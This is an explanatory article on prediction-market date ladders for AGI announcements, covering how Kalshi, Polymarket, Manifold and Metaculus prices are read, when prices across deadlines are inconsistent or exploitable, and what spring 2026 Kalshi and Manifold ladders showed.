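# Inconsistent probabilities across deadlines in prediction markets on AI timelines

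## What is a date ladder, and how are its prices read?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event, such as an election result or a product release. Several of these exchanges list contracts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do the intellectual work a person can, though definitions differ. In *When Will We Reach AGI*, an article for the technology news outlet The Information, Drew treated such bets as possible clues to what people who follow AI closely expect.

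A date ladder is a set of yes/no contracts on one event with successive deadlines. Each contract is called a rung and is identified by its deadline. In April 2026, for example, Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, offered three contracts on whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would announce that it had attained AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing of those contracts in a cryptocurrency wallet app, put an announcement before 2027 at 15%, before 2028 at 26% and before 2030 at 44%. The curve of prices across the deadlines at one moment is called the term structure. The phrase comes from bond markets, where it means the pattern of interest rates across loans of different lengths.

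### From a price to a probability

A yes/no contract pays $1 if the event happens by the deadline and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a trader believes the event has probability p and can buy the contract for c dollars. She gains 1 − c with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p, so her expected profit is p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c. She should buy when the price is below her probability and sell when it is above. In an example from Manifold, a play-money prediction site, a share costs 50 cents and the true probability is 60%, so the buyer's expected profit is 10 cents a share. Her buying pushes the price up, and she has a reason to keep buying until it reaches 60 cents. This is why a price of 26 cents is read as a 26% chance.

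Reading a price as a probability is an approximation, and a rough one for distant deadlines. It assumes that someone has noticed any mispricing, has money available to trade, and thinks the gain is worth the fees and the wait. A dollar that arrives in 2030 is also worth less than a dollar now.

Let T be the date of OpenAI's announcement, with T infinite if it never comes. Each rung of the ladder pays out if T falls on or before its deadline t, so its price estimates the cumulative probability P(T ≤ t). If OpenAI made its announcement in June 2027, the first of Kalshi's three rungs would pay nothing and the other two would each pay $1. Any announcement that meets an early deadline also meets every later one, so the probability for a later deadline cannot be lower.

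Subtracting each rung's price from the next gives the probability that the event happens between those two deadlines. The April prices imply a 15% chance of an announcement by the end of 2026, 11% in 2027, and 18% in 2028 or 2029. The remaining 56% covers everything from 2030 onward, including the possibility that OpenAI never makes the announcement. Kalshi had no "before 2029" rung in that listing, so the prices don't show how the 18% divides between 2028 and 2029.

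The date labels can be misread. Under the rule that Solflare reproduces, Kalshi's "before 2030" contract covers announcements up to 31 December 2029. The creator of one Manifold market with "by which years" in its title had to clarify that "by" means "before", so a release on 1 July 2027 would make the 2027 answer resolve No. Reading "by 2027" as including 2027 moves the deadline by a full year, and 2027 accounted for 11 points on Kalshi's April curve. Some apparent disagreements between platforms will be due only to this kind of misreading.

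### Bid, ask, midpoint and last trade

A contract has several prices, even though only a single percentage appears beside it. Kalshi and Polymarket, a large exchange built on cryptocurrency, both run order books, which are lists of current offers to buy and sell. Kalshi's *The orderbook* describes a resting order as an offer that is not matched immediately and so waits in the list. The bid is the highest price a waiting buyer will pay, the ask is the lowest price a waiting seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them.

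In Polymarket's example, a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 cents produce a displayed price of 37%, the midpoint. Traders may not be able to get that price. Someone buying immediately pays 40 cents, and someone selling immediately gets 34. When the spread is wider than 10 cents, Polymarket shows the price of the last trade instead. Suppose one rung of a ladder has a bid of 20 cents and an ask of 24, and the rung for the next deadline has a bid of 18 and an ask of 34. The first would show the midpoint, 22%, while the second would show its last trade, which might be weeks old. If that trade was at 19 cents, the later deadline would appear less likely than the earlier one, although no current offers imply this. A stale price is a displayed price that has had no trade or new quote since the odds changed, whether because of news or because time passed.

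Each contract also has a No side, and the two sides share one order book. On Polymarket, when one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, the exchange takes the combined dollar and creates a Yes token for the first and a No token for the second. A bid of 88 cents for No is therefore equivalent to an offer to sell Yes at 12 cents. Kalshi likewise treats a purchase of Yes as the bid side and a purchase of No as the ask side, according to its technical documentation.

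Real trades show how little information a last price can contain. Struct, an online explorer for Polymarket data, listed the recent deals in Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement in June 2026. In the newest deal, three hours old, someone had sold 118 Yes shares at 11.6 cents each, for $13.70 in all. Over the preceding six days Yes had traded between 11.5 and 13 cents, and the other side of several deals was No at 88 cents, equivalent to Yes at 12. A steady bid near 12 cents and a steady ask at 13, less small fees, would produce this pattern. A chart of last trades would then move up and down by a point as buyers and sellers took turns, even if nobody had changed their view of OpenAI.

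Two other numbers, volume and open interest, describe the trading activity behind a price. Volume is the total number of contracts traded so far, while open interest is the number of unsettled contracts that traders currently hold. If Ana buys 100 Yes contracts while Ben takes the 100 matching No contracts, volume and open interest both rise by 100. If Ana later sells hers to Carl, volume rises by another 100, but open interest stays the same because Carl has replaced her. The data company Dune, which republishes Kalshi's figures, records open interest in contracts and the last traded price in a separate field. If open interest is 10,000 contracts and the price is 15 cents, settlement will pay $10,000 to one side or the other, and the Yes holders' positions are currently worth about $1,500.

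### Manifold and Metaculus

Manifold uses play money called mana. New users get 1,000 mana free, which they cannot convert to cash. Anyone can create a market on any question. Manifold fills a trade first against other users' limit orders, which are offers to bet at a chosen probability. It then fills any remainder against an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of Yes and No shares and always quotes a price.

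In its simplest form, the program keeps the product of the Yes and No share counts in its pool constant, and it displays a probability of No / (Yes + No). If the pool has 100 of each, the probability is 50%. When a trader spends 50 mana on Yes, the program converts the mana into 50 Yes and 50 No shares and adds them to the pool, making 150 of each. It then gives the trader Yes shares until the product is back to 10,000, which leaves 66.7 Yes and 150 No. The trader gets 83.3 Yes shares at an average price of 0.60 mana, and the probability rises to 69%. If the pool had started with 1,000 of each, the same bet would have raised the probability only to 52.4%. Manifold accordingly describes markets with more liquidity, meaning more capital to trade against, as typically more trustworthy.

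The price on Manifold then stays where the last trader left it until someone trades again. On an order book, by contrast, a professional who changes her mind can cancel her offer and post a new one, which moves the midpoint without a trade. Other things equal, the chance of AGI before 2027 should fall with every month that passes without AGI, but the displayed probability falls only if someone spends mana on No. Where each deadline has its own pool, a bet on one rung doesn't change the price of the next.

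Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site is not a prediction market and that its forecasters buy no shares and stake no money. They submit probabilities, which Metaculus scores once the outcome is known. According to the site's user guide, the published Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Nobody can profit from an error in that median by trading against it, and a forecaster who thinks it is wrong can only add another forecast.

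For questions about when something will happen, Metaculus lets each forecaster build a probability distribution over dates from up to five bell-shaped components, and can display it as a cumulative curve. A cumulative curve never falls as the date gets later, and neither does a date-by-date average or median of several curves. The probabilities in the site's question groups, which collect separate yes/no questions on one page, can fall from one deadline to the next. Forecasters can answer for some deadlines and skip others, so the probabilities for neighbouring deadlines may come from different sets of forecasters.

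Kalshi gives a probability for each of several fixed dates, while Metaculus usually summarises the curve for a date question by giving the dates at which it reaches fixed probabilities. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a lower quartile of 28 November 2027, a median of July 2032 and an upper quartile of December 2041. These are equivalent to prices of 25%, 50% and 75% on a ladder with those three dates as deadlines. The forecast also gave a 1.4% probability to dates after 2199.

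### The main AI ladders

The table lists the AGI contracts and questions that people most readily compare. They differ in the events they cover as well as in their deadlines.

| Platform | Event | Deadlines | Who decides | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | Before 2027, 2028 and 2030 | Kalshi, verifying the outcome from OpenAI | Real |
| Kalshi | Any company announces that it has achieved AGI | Thirteen successive deadlines | Kalshi | Real |
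| Polymarket | OpenAI or its official representative announces that it has created an AGI | 31 December 2026 only | Approved proposers, with an outside arbitration system | Real |
| Manifold, RemNi's series | Someone creates and publicly announces an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can | A separate market for each year, up to "before 2048" | Manifold's moderators | Play |
| Manifold, Hendrycks definition | A developer releases to outside customers a system with an AGI score above 95% | Before 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032 and 2035 | The market's creator, using a score from the definition's authors or a credible third party | Play |
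| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Someone devises, tests and publicly announces the first such system | None: one curve over dates, open until 2200 | Metaculus administrators | None |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | The same, for a more demanding standard | None: one curve over dates, open until December 2199 | Metaculus administrators | None |

Kalshi and Polymarket both tie their OpenAI contracts to an announcement, so a Yes bet would pay nothing if OpenAI had a system that met every definition of AGI but did not announce it. Polymarket's rule, as Struct reproduces it, uses official information from OpenAI as the primary source but also allows a consensus of credible reporting. According to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, approved proposers submit the outcome, and arbitration runs through the UMA "optimistic oracle", which accepts a proposed answer unless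 someone disputes it in time.

RemNi, a Manifold user, built the longest series by hand. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* links to 25 markets with the same criteria, starting with one on whether AGI emerged in 2023. Each market has its own page and pool. One trader said that RemNi is gone and that moderators will have to settle the series. In November 2025, a moderator wrote that the 2027 market will resolve No if another market, on the specific year AGI arrives, resolves No for 2026 and every earlier year. If that market resolves Yes, the moderators will look into the details before deciding.

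Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* puts all its rungs on one page. It uses the AGI definition of the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who score a system on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. One sufficiently capable release would make every later year resolve Yes, so the answers cannot sum to 100% as the candidates in an election would. The two Metaculus questions are older. Anthony (2020) opened the first, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January of that year, and the harder one followed in August. The harder question's criteria include passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges trying to expose the machine may send it text, images and audio, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question traded in mana.

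Four of these contracts have a deadline at the end of December 2026, less than three months away as of early October: Kalshi's "before 2027" rung on OpenAI, Polymarket's only contract, RemNi's "before 2027" market, and the 2027 answer under the Hendrycks definition. They may not all settle at once, because the Hendrycks market allows six months after a model's release for somebody to announce its score. A system released in late December could leave that answer open until the middle of 2027.

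## Which combinations of prices are impossible, and which are only odd?

Kalshi's OpenAI ladder has three rungs, each of which can resolve yes or no, giving eight combinations. Only four of these can occur: all three rungs pay, only the last two, only the last one, or none. In general, a ladder with K rungs has K + 1 possible outcomes out of 2^K combinations, so Kalshi's thirteen-rung ladder on any company has 14 out of 8,192. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) calls two markets dependent when some combinations of their outcomes cannot happen.

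Prices are coherent if some set of probabilities over the possible outcomes would produce them. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) expresses this geometrically, with the expected payoffs that some belief could justify being exactly the weighted averages of the possible payoffs. For the OpenAI ladder, the possible payoffs are (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Weighting them by the April chances for the four periods (15%, 11%, 18% and 56%) gives that month's prices. If the middle price had been 12 cents, the probability of an announcement in 2027 would have had to be −3%, which is impossible.

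Write F(d) for the probability that the event happens by deadline d. These constraints follow:

- F(d₁) ≤ F(d₂) when d₁ comes before d₂.
- P(Yes) + P(No) = 1 for any one contract.
- P(2027) + P(2028) + P(2029) + … ≤ 1, where each term is the chance that the event first happens in that year.
- P(A) ≤ P(B) when A and B are nested events, meaning that A cannot happen without B.
- F(d) = 0 once d has passed without the event.

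On Polymarket, anyone can split a dollar into a Yes share and a No share, or merge the pair back into a dollar. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) therefore treats Yes + No = 1 as an identity. Displayed prices still don't have to add up to exactly a dollar. In early 2026 Octagon AI, a site with reports on Kalshi's markets, showed the OpenAI contracts at 16 cents for Yes and 85 for No before 2027, 28 and 73 before 2028, and 48 and 57 before 2030. The sums are $1.01, $1.01 and $1.05. If these were the prices a buyer would have paid, they were consistent. An offer to sell No at 57 cents is equivalent to a bid for Yes at 43, so the extra 5 cents on the 2030 contract are the spread between that bid and the 48-cent ask. A sum below one dollar would be a violation, because a trader could buy both shares for less than the dollar they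 are certain to return. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) says this rarely happens, because most platforms set both prices through one mechanism.

Some markets ask in which year AGI will arrive, and at most one year can be right. If the list of answers includes "later or never", the probabilities must sum to exactly 100%. Without that answer, a total of 60% is fine, and the other 40% is the chance of a later date or none. A total above 100% is an error that traders can exploit. If 2027, 2028 and 2029 trade at 40, 35 and 30 cents, buying No on all three costs 60 + 65 + 70 = 195 cents and pays at least 200 cents, because at least two of the three must resolve No. Adding the probabilities for every year up to date d gives F(d), so one can check a market on years against a ladder on the same event.

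Nesting links prices across ladders. An announcement by OpenAI is an announcement by a company, so Kalshi's OpenAI rung for a given date should not have a higher probability than its any-company rung for that date or any later one. But the nesting has to hold in the markets' resolution rules, not just their titles. These rules fix what counts as the event, by when, and who decides. Gebele and Matthes compare two markets on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi's uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket's uses one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations often record different temperatures, so a reading above 90 degrees in the park doesn't guarantee one above 85 at the airport, and prices that seem to violate the nesting rule may be sensible. Definitions of AGI leave far more room for such mismatches than temperature readings do.

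The rule on past deadlines also depends on the resolution text. Manifold's Hendrycks market allows six months for scoring, so the price of its answer for a given year can reasonably stay above zero for a while after that year's deadline.

### Why a later deadline cannot be cheaper

Suppose a contract with an earlier deadline trades at 62 cents and one on the same event with a later deadline trades at 58. This is an inversion, meaning that the later deadline has the lower price. A trader can buy No on the earlier contract for 38 cents and Yes on the later one for 58, paying 96 cents for the pair.

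| When the event happens | No on d₁ pays | Yes on d₂ pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By d₁ | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| After d₁ but by d₂ | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| After d₂, or never | $1 | $0 | $1 |

Suppose a trader pays 96 cents in total for NO on an earlier deadline, d₁, and YES on a later one, d₂. She receives at least a dollar in every case, so she makes at least 4 cents without any opinion about AI. If F(d) is the YES price for deadline d, the pair costs (1 − F(d₁)) + F(d₂), which is below one dollar exactly when F(d₂) is below F(d₁). Her purchases lower the YES price for the earlier deadline and raise it for the later one. She can repeat the trade until the later deadline's price is no longer the lower one.

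The same trade exists in sport. A basketball team cannot win by two points or more without winning, so a contract on the larger margin should never cost more than a contract on the win. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) looked for cases in which a trader could buy "team A wins" and "team A does not win by two or more" for a combined price of less than a dollar. It found 290 such episodes among 8.59 million market states, most of them in the final minutes of play, with a median return of about 1%. Both contracts pay if team A wins by exactly one point, but this never happened in the data.

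On an AI ladder the double payment is much more plausible, because the gap between two deadlines is often a year or more. If the trader above thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive in that gap, her expected profit is 14 cents, of which only 4 are guaranteed. The proof assumes that a dollar is worth the same whenever it arrives. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) models a price as the expected payoff times a discount for the wait, and that discount can weaken the ordering rule if the later rung pays only after its own deadline.

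### Inversions that nobody can trade

A chart of midpoints doesn't show the prices at which the trader can buy. Suppose an earlier rung has a bid of 14 cents and an ask of 20, and a later rung has a bid of 13 and an ask of 17. The midpoints are 17 and 15, so the displayed ladder has an inversion of two points. To exploit it, she would buy No on the earlier rung for 100 − 14 = 86 cents and Yes on the later one for 17. The pair costs $1.03 and guarantees a payout of only $1, so she would lose 3 cents unless the event happened between the two deadlines.

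In general she pays 1 − bid(d₁) for No on the earlier rung and ask(d₂) for Yes on the later one, plus fees. The total is below a dollar when

bid(d₁) − ask(d₂) > fees.

This is the condition for an executable inversion. The difference between the midpoints equals bid(d₁) − ask(d₂) plus half the combined spreads. In the example, the spreads of 6 and 4 cents add 5 cents, which turns a tradeable difference of −3 cents into a displayed inversion of 2 cents. A midpoint inversion gives a sure profit only if it is larger than half the combined spreads plus the fees. Octagon AI's listing implies spreads of 1 and 5 cents for the last two OpenAI rungs, so their midpoints could be inverted by up to 3 cents without offering a sure profit, even with no fees.

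The number of contracts available also matters, since the best bid and ask may cover only a few. A 3-cent inversion available on ten contracts is worth 30 cents in total. Gebele and colleagues account for this by computing the cost of a whole trade. They work through the order books of all the contracts at once, taking the cheapest offers first, and subtract fees.

The condition is easier to meet on Manifold, where a market maker always quotes a price. A trader can nearly always exploit an inversion between two of its pools with a small bet, although the profit is in mana and shrinks with each share bought. Metaculus has no trading, so readers can only check the displayed probabilities.

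Inversions seem to be rare in the markets where they have been easiest to count. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examined 282 Polymarket ladders on geopolitical conflicts, using 12,573 daily observations of individual ladders. A later deadline was cheaper than an earlier one by more than 2 cents in only 0.6% of these observations, or about 75. Traders may have been able to exploit even fewer, because the prices were from the last trades, which could be up to three days old.

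### Curves that break no rule

In mid-June 2026 a price tracker showed Kalshi's OpenAI contracts at 5% before 2027, 29% before 2028 and 45% before 2030. The prices rise with the deadline, so no trade guarantees a profit. They still look odd, because they imply a 24% chance for 2027 but only 16% for 2028 and 2029 combined.

The useful quantity here is the conditional interval probability, the chance that the event happens between two deadlines given that it has not happened by the first:

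(F(d₂) − F(d₁)) / (1 − F(d₁)).

The implied chance that the event happens in 2027, if it hasn't happened earlier, is (0.29 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 25%. For 2028 and 2029 together, the same calculation gives (0.45 − 0.29) / 0.71, or about 23%. This second figure covers two years. If the chance is the same in each, the yearly figure to compare with 25% is 1 − √(0.55 / 0.71), or about 12%.

| Period | Chance of an announcement in it | Chance if none came earlier | Equivalent yearly chance |
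|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June to December 2026 | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| 2027 | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 and 2029 | 16% | 23% | 12% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 55% | | |

So the yearly chance of an announcement is nearly three times as high in 2027 as in the rest of 2026, and then it halves. One might expect it to keep rising if AI keeps improving.

To get a smooth curve for comparison, Fan and colleagues take the price of the last rung as given and assume the same daily chance until that deadline. For the June ladder, this gives 9%, 23% and 45%. The actual price of the first rung was 4 points below that curve, and the price of the middle rung was 6 points above it. *ForesightFlow* (2026), which uses a constant chance to work out how a deadline contract should behave without news, suggests the Weibull distribution as a refinement. Under a Weibull distribution, the chance can rise or fall over time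 but can't do one and then the other, so it would not fit the June prices exactly either.

None of this makes the prices wrong. Fan and colleagues describe a ladder on an American strike on Iran in which the implied daily chance fell far more steeply. One week before the strike of 28 February 2026, traders put the chance of a strike at 20% by 28 February, 63% by 31 March and 75% by 31 December. Those prices imply a daily chance of about 3% in the first week, 2.5% in March and only 0.14% from April onward. That is a reasonable view of a military crisis, which tends either to escalate quickly or to subside.

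The equivalent belief about OpenAI might be doubt that the company will ever make the announcement. Statisticians use split-population models when some members of a group will never experience an event. Suppose that, if 2026 ends without an announcement, there is a 47% chance that OpenAI is willing to make one eventually, and that a willing OpenAI would do so with a 54% chance each year. This gives a 25% chance for 2027 and, if that year also passes without an announcement, 23% for the next two years together, as in the June prices. The yearly chance falls because each year of silence makes it more likely that OpenAI is unwilling. But the same numbers leave only about an 8% chance that an announcement would ever come after 2029 if none had come by then. Someone who finds this too low has reason to reject the explanation. The listed OpenAI ladder had no deadline after "before 2030", so its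 prices can't be used to check this figure.

Disagreement among traders could have a similar effect. Devanur and colleagues note that when risk aversion is the only limit on how much people bet, a price can be read as a weighted average of their beliefs. Suppose half the weight belongs to traders who put the chance of an announcement at 40% each year, and half to traders who put it at 2%. The averaged prices imply a 21% chance in the first year, 16% in the second and 12% in the third, assuming no earlier announcement, even though every trader expects the yearly chance to stay constant.

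Neither explanation accounts for the rise between 2026 and 2027. Traders would need a reason to single out 2027, such as a model that they expect OpenAI to finish that year, or confidence that nothing was in preparation for the second half of 2026. The April prices implied a 13% chance for 2027 and the same 13% a year for 2028 and 2029. If nothing but time had passed by mid-June, the prices for the three deadlines would have moved from 15%, 26% and 44% to about 11%, 23% and 41%. Instead, the first fell further, to 5%, while the other two rose. Traders may have expected a postponement from late 2026 to 2027, or the displayed price for the middle deadline may have been stale or pushed up by a few buyers. The three percentages aren't enough to tell which, so one would want to see the bids, asks and recent trades before reading much into the rise.

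If 2026 ends without an announcement and traders learn nothing else, the conditional figures imply that "before 2027" should fall to zero, "before 2028" from 29% to 25%, and "before 2030" from 45% to 42%. Prices could therefore drop by this much in January without anyone having become more sceptical about 2027.

### Measuring the size of a violation

The difference in cents is the right measure of an inversion for a trader who uses the bid and the ask and allows for fees and size, but it is less useful for comparing inconsistencies at different probabilities. Inversions from 62% to 58% and from 5% to 1% are both 4 points, but in the second case the earlier deadline has five times the probability of the later one.

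*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, develops an alternative called the arbitrage metric. The metric is meant to test language models' forecasts before the outcomes are known. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2028, but one can check whether it is consistent with the same model's other forecasts.

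The metric treats the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of an imaginary automated market maker with logarithmic pricing and a subsidy of $1. A trader who moves the price of an event from q to p earns ln(p/q) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. She chooses new prices for all the related questions to maximize her total profit in the worst case, and that guaranteed profit is the size of the violation, V. If the probabilities are consistent, she can't guarantee a profit, and V is zero.

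Paleka and colleagues derive a closed formula for two questions that mean the same thing but have different probabilities. It also works for an inverted pair of rungs, because the trader does best by moving both to one common price. With a for the earlier rung and b for the later one, where a is larger than b,

V = −2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))).

When the prices are 62% and 58%, she moves both to about 60%. She earns 0.17 cents if the event happens by the first deadline, after the second, or never, and about 8.5 cents if it happens between the two. V is the guaranteed amount, 0.0017. This is much less than the 4 cents in the earlier example, where she could buy a whole contract of each at fixed prices, because the imaginary market maker changes its prices as she trades.

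For 5% and 1%, V is about 0.016, more than nine times as large as for 62% and 58%. Paleka and colleagues count a forecast as failing when V reaches 0.01, roughly the violation of a forecaster who gives the two sides of an election 50% and 60%. Near 50%, the earlier deadline's probability has to exceed the later one's by about 10 points to fail, as with 60% and 50%. The pair at 62% and 58% would pass, though it is just as impossible. The threshold is a tolerance for noise, and Paleka and colleagues say they had to pick some value.

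On this test, o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, failed 27% of the checks in which one event implied another when the questions came from forecasting platforms, and 18% when they came from news articles. These checks correspond to the ordering of a ladder. The model did worse on negation checks, where the probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to one, failing 58% on the platform questions and 52% on the news questions. Across the models tested, those that were less consistent on implied events also tended to be less accurate, but the correlation was only moderate, at 0.51 on the platform questions and 0.21 on the news questions. The sample of models was small, and the results may not carry over to markets. Still, a lack of inversions is not a good reason to assume that a ladder is accurate.

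The metric needs only probabilities, so it also works on Metaculus, which has no order book. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the bid and ask are still needed to tell whether a trade would guarantee a profit. The midpoints of 17% and 15% in the earlier example give a V above zero, but the only available trade did not guarantee a profit and could lose 3 cents.

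## What do the AI ladders show when they are checked date by date?

Kalshi's ladder on whether any company will announce AGI has thirteen deadlines, most of them three months apart. On 8 April 2026, three of these deadlines had a lower last-trade price than the deadline before them. Nobody could have made a sure profit from any of these inversions.

Octagon AI listed a Yes price, a No price and a last trade for each of the thirteen rungs that day. On every rung, the Yes and No prices add up to 1 to 7 cents more than a dollar, as they would if a trader could buy each side at those prices. Each bid for Yes in the table is a dollar minus the No price. All prices are in cents, and each deadline is the first day of the month.

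| Announcement before | Bid | Ask | Midpoint | Last trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 11 | 16 | 13.5 | 17 |
| October 2026 | 16 | 19 | 17.5 | 19 |
| January 2027 | 23 | 28 | 25.5 | 28 |
| April 2027 | 30 | 31 | 30.5 | 31 |
| July 2027 | 39 | 40 | 39.5 | 41 |
| October 2027 | 40 | 41 | 40.5 | 40 |
| January 2028 | 42 | 49 | 45.5 | 50 |
| April 2028 | 46 | 52 | 49 | 46 |
| July 2028 | 49 | 54 | 51.5 | 52 |
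| October 2028 | 50 | 56 | 53 | 56 |
| January 2029 | 59 | 63 | 61 | 59 |
| January 2030 | 61 | 62 | 61.5 | 58 |
| January 2031 | 59 | 64 | 61.5 | 61 |

This ladder has inversions in its last trades, asks and bids, but not in its midpoints. The last trades fall three times, from 41 to 40, from 50 to 46 and from 59 to 58. The asks fall once, from 63 to 62 between the January 2029 and January 2030 deadlines, and the bids fall once, from 61 to 59 between the January 2030 and January 2031 deadlines. The last two midpoints are equal.

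The thirteen rungs form 78 pairs of an earlier and a later deadline, and none had an executable inversion. Buying No on the earlier deadline and Yes on the later one pays at least $1, but the cheapest such pair, July and October 2027, cost 61¢ + 41¢ = $1.02 before fees. Every other pair cost at least $1.03. The largest inversion in the last trades, between January and April 2028, would have cost $1.10 to trade. That inversion is also small on the arbitrage metric of Paleka and colleagues, at about 0.0016 against their threshold of 0.01.

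The inversions seem to come from comparing a purchase at one deadline with a sale at the next. The last trade on the January 2028 rung was at 50 cents, a cent above the current ask, so it was probably a purchase. The last trade on the April 2028 rung was at 46 cents, exactly the bid, so it was probably a sale. These two trades made the later deadline look 4 points less likely, even though its bid and ask were both higher than January's. The same pattern appears in 2027, where July's last trade was a cent above the ask and October's was at the bid.

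The inversion at January 2030 came instead from a stale price. The 58% reflected a last trade at 58 cents, but buyers were now offering 61. Nobody would sell at 58 with a bid of 61 available, so the bid must have risen since that trade. The inversion disappears when the midpoints replace the last trades.

Closely spaced deadlines make such accidents likely. The median spread on this ladder was 5 cents, and the midpoints of neighbouring rungs were typically less than 4 cents apart. Another set of quotes from April had wider spreads, with bid/ask prices of 38/46 cents before October 2027, 42/50 before January 2028, 54/62 before January 2030 and 62/65 before January 2031. These midpoints were also in order, and no pair of rungs offered a sure profit. But if the last trades had been a purchase of the October 2027 rung at 46 and a sale of the January 2028 rung at 42, they would again have shown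 a 4-point inversion.

### Other inversions on the Kalshi ladder

An inversion had also appeared on 28 March, when PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026), a page on a site that collects market odds, listed a 51% chance of an announcement before April 2028 and a 48% chance of one before July 2028. The site doesn't say whether these odds are midpoints, asks or last trades, so they don't show whether anyone could have traded on the difference. Eleven days later, the midpoints for the same two deadlines were in order, at 49 and 51.5 cents.

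The March inversion may have extended to October 2028. PredictMarketCap listed only five rungs, sorted by price rather than by date, and October 2028 was not among them. If those five were the highest-priced, October 2028 was at 48% or lower, which would put it below April 2028 too.

Differences in the resolution rules don't explain these inversions. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that also offers the contracts, reproduces the rule for the April 2028 rung. A company must say explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and descriptions such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" don't count. The short version of the January 2031 rule is the same as the opening of the April 2028 rule except for the date. Both require the announcement to come "after market issuance". Even if Kalshi listed the later rung after the earlier one, this requirement can't affect two rungs that are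 both still open, because an announcement made between the two listings would already have settled the earlier rung.

In June 2026, the January 2030 rung had a bid of 68 cents and an ask of 72, while the January 2031 rung was shown as a single figure of 69%. That is an inversion of one cent, since the midpoint of the 2030 rung was 70. A trader could have guaranteed a profit only if the ask on the 2031 rung had been below 68 cents by more than the fees.

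What the 69 could have meant matters here:

- If it was the ask, the pair of contracts cost 32 + 69 = $1.01.
- If it was the bid or the midpoint, the ask was at least 69 cents, so the pair cost at least as much.
- If it was the last trade, the ask could have been anywhere, including below 68 cents.

An executable inversion could have existed only under the last possibility, and nothing in the June figures indicates that one did. The spread on the 2030 rung is enough to explain the difference. Someone who thought the chance of an announcement was 68.5% before 2030 and 69% before 2031 would have found nothing wrong with either price.

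Some inversions may last only a day. Octagon AI recorded the April 2027 rung rising from 22% to 31% on 8 April and found no news to explain it. The same listing showed the January 2027 rung at 28%. If that rung was also at 28% on 7 April, the April rung was 6 points below it that day, an inversion that a capture one day later would miss.

The July 2026 rung had moved even more erratically. It rose from 5% to 14% on 28 March, fell from 16% to 7% on 1 April, fell again from 14% to 6% on 5 April and was back at 14% the next day. Octagon AI found no news behind these moves either, and many days had no trades. Comparing this rung with its neighbour would have given very different results on different days.

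Three of the four Kalshi captures thus contain a displayed inversion, and in two of them the inversion exceeded 2 cents. On Polymarket's conflict ladders, Fan and colleagues found inversions of that size in only 0.6% of their daily observations. The Kalshi ladder may really be less consistent, because it has many closely spaced rungs. But four captures are too few to show how often inversions occur, especially since they weren't chosen at random and people are more likely to save a price that looks strange. None of the four shows an inversion that a trader could certainly have exploited.

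All these prices also predate OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. They are evidence of how consistent the ladder was in the spring and early summer, not of current odds.

### A curve that is in order but hard to believe

The April midpoints break no rule, but they imply a strange forecast. They give an 8% chance that the first announcement comes in the last three months of 2028, then 0.5% for all of 2029 and 0% for 2030. Taken literally, they mean that a company that had not announced AGI by the start of 2029 would almost certainly not announce it in the next two years.

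Part of this comes from the spreads, because a trader's real estimate could lie anywhere between the bid and the ask. Within the quotes for these two rungs, the drop in the annual chance is smallest if the true chance of an announcement was 59% before January 2029 (the bid) and 64% before January 2031 (the ask). The conditional chance for 2029 and 2030 together would then be 5/41, or 12%, which is about 6% a year. The chance in the preceding period would have had to average about 28% a year to reach 59% by the end of 2028.

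Traders could believe that the yearly chance falls with time. Octagon AI's summary of their arguments includes the possibility that a company would claim AGI for marketing or strategic reasons, whether or not it had built it. If many people expected such a claim either soon or not at all, the yearly chance would fall, as in the split-population example for OpenAI. But a fall from 28% to 6% is large, so it seems more likely that traders paid less attention to the last two rungs, or priced them lower for some reason other than the probability.

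A long wait for payment is one such reason, but it is weaker here because, under the rule in Octagon AI's listing, the market closes early if a qualifying announcement occurs. Someone holding Yes on the 2031 rung should therefore not have to wait until 2031 to be paid for an announcement in 2027. Someone holding No may have to wait that long, since No can't win until the deadline has passed.

The ladder was also consistent with Kalshi's contracts on OpenAI alone. The any-company contracts for before 2027, 2028 and 2030 had bids of 23, 42 and 61 cents, all above the April prices of 15, 26 and 44 cents for OpenAI.

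### Manifold's yearly markets

RemNi's markets have separate pages and pools, so no mechanism keeps the price for a later deadline at or above the price for an earlier one. The prices were still in that order for 2026, 2028 and 2029 in autumn 2025, and for 2027, 2028 and 2029 in spring 2026. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* was at 1.1% around 1 November 2025. *Will we get AGI before 2028?* was at 15% a few days earlier and 14% by 4 November, and *Will we get AGI before 2029?* was at 25% around 23 November.

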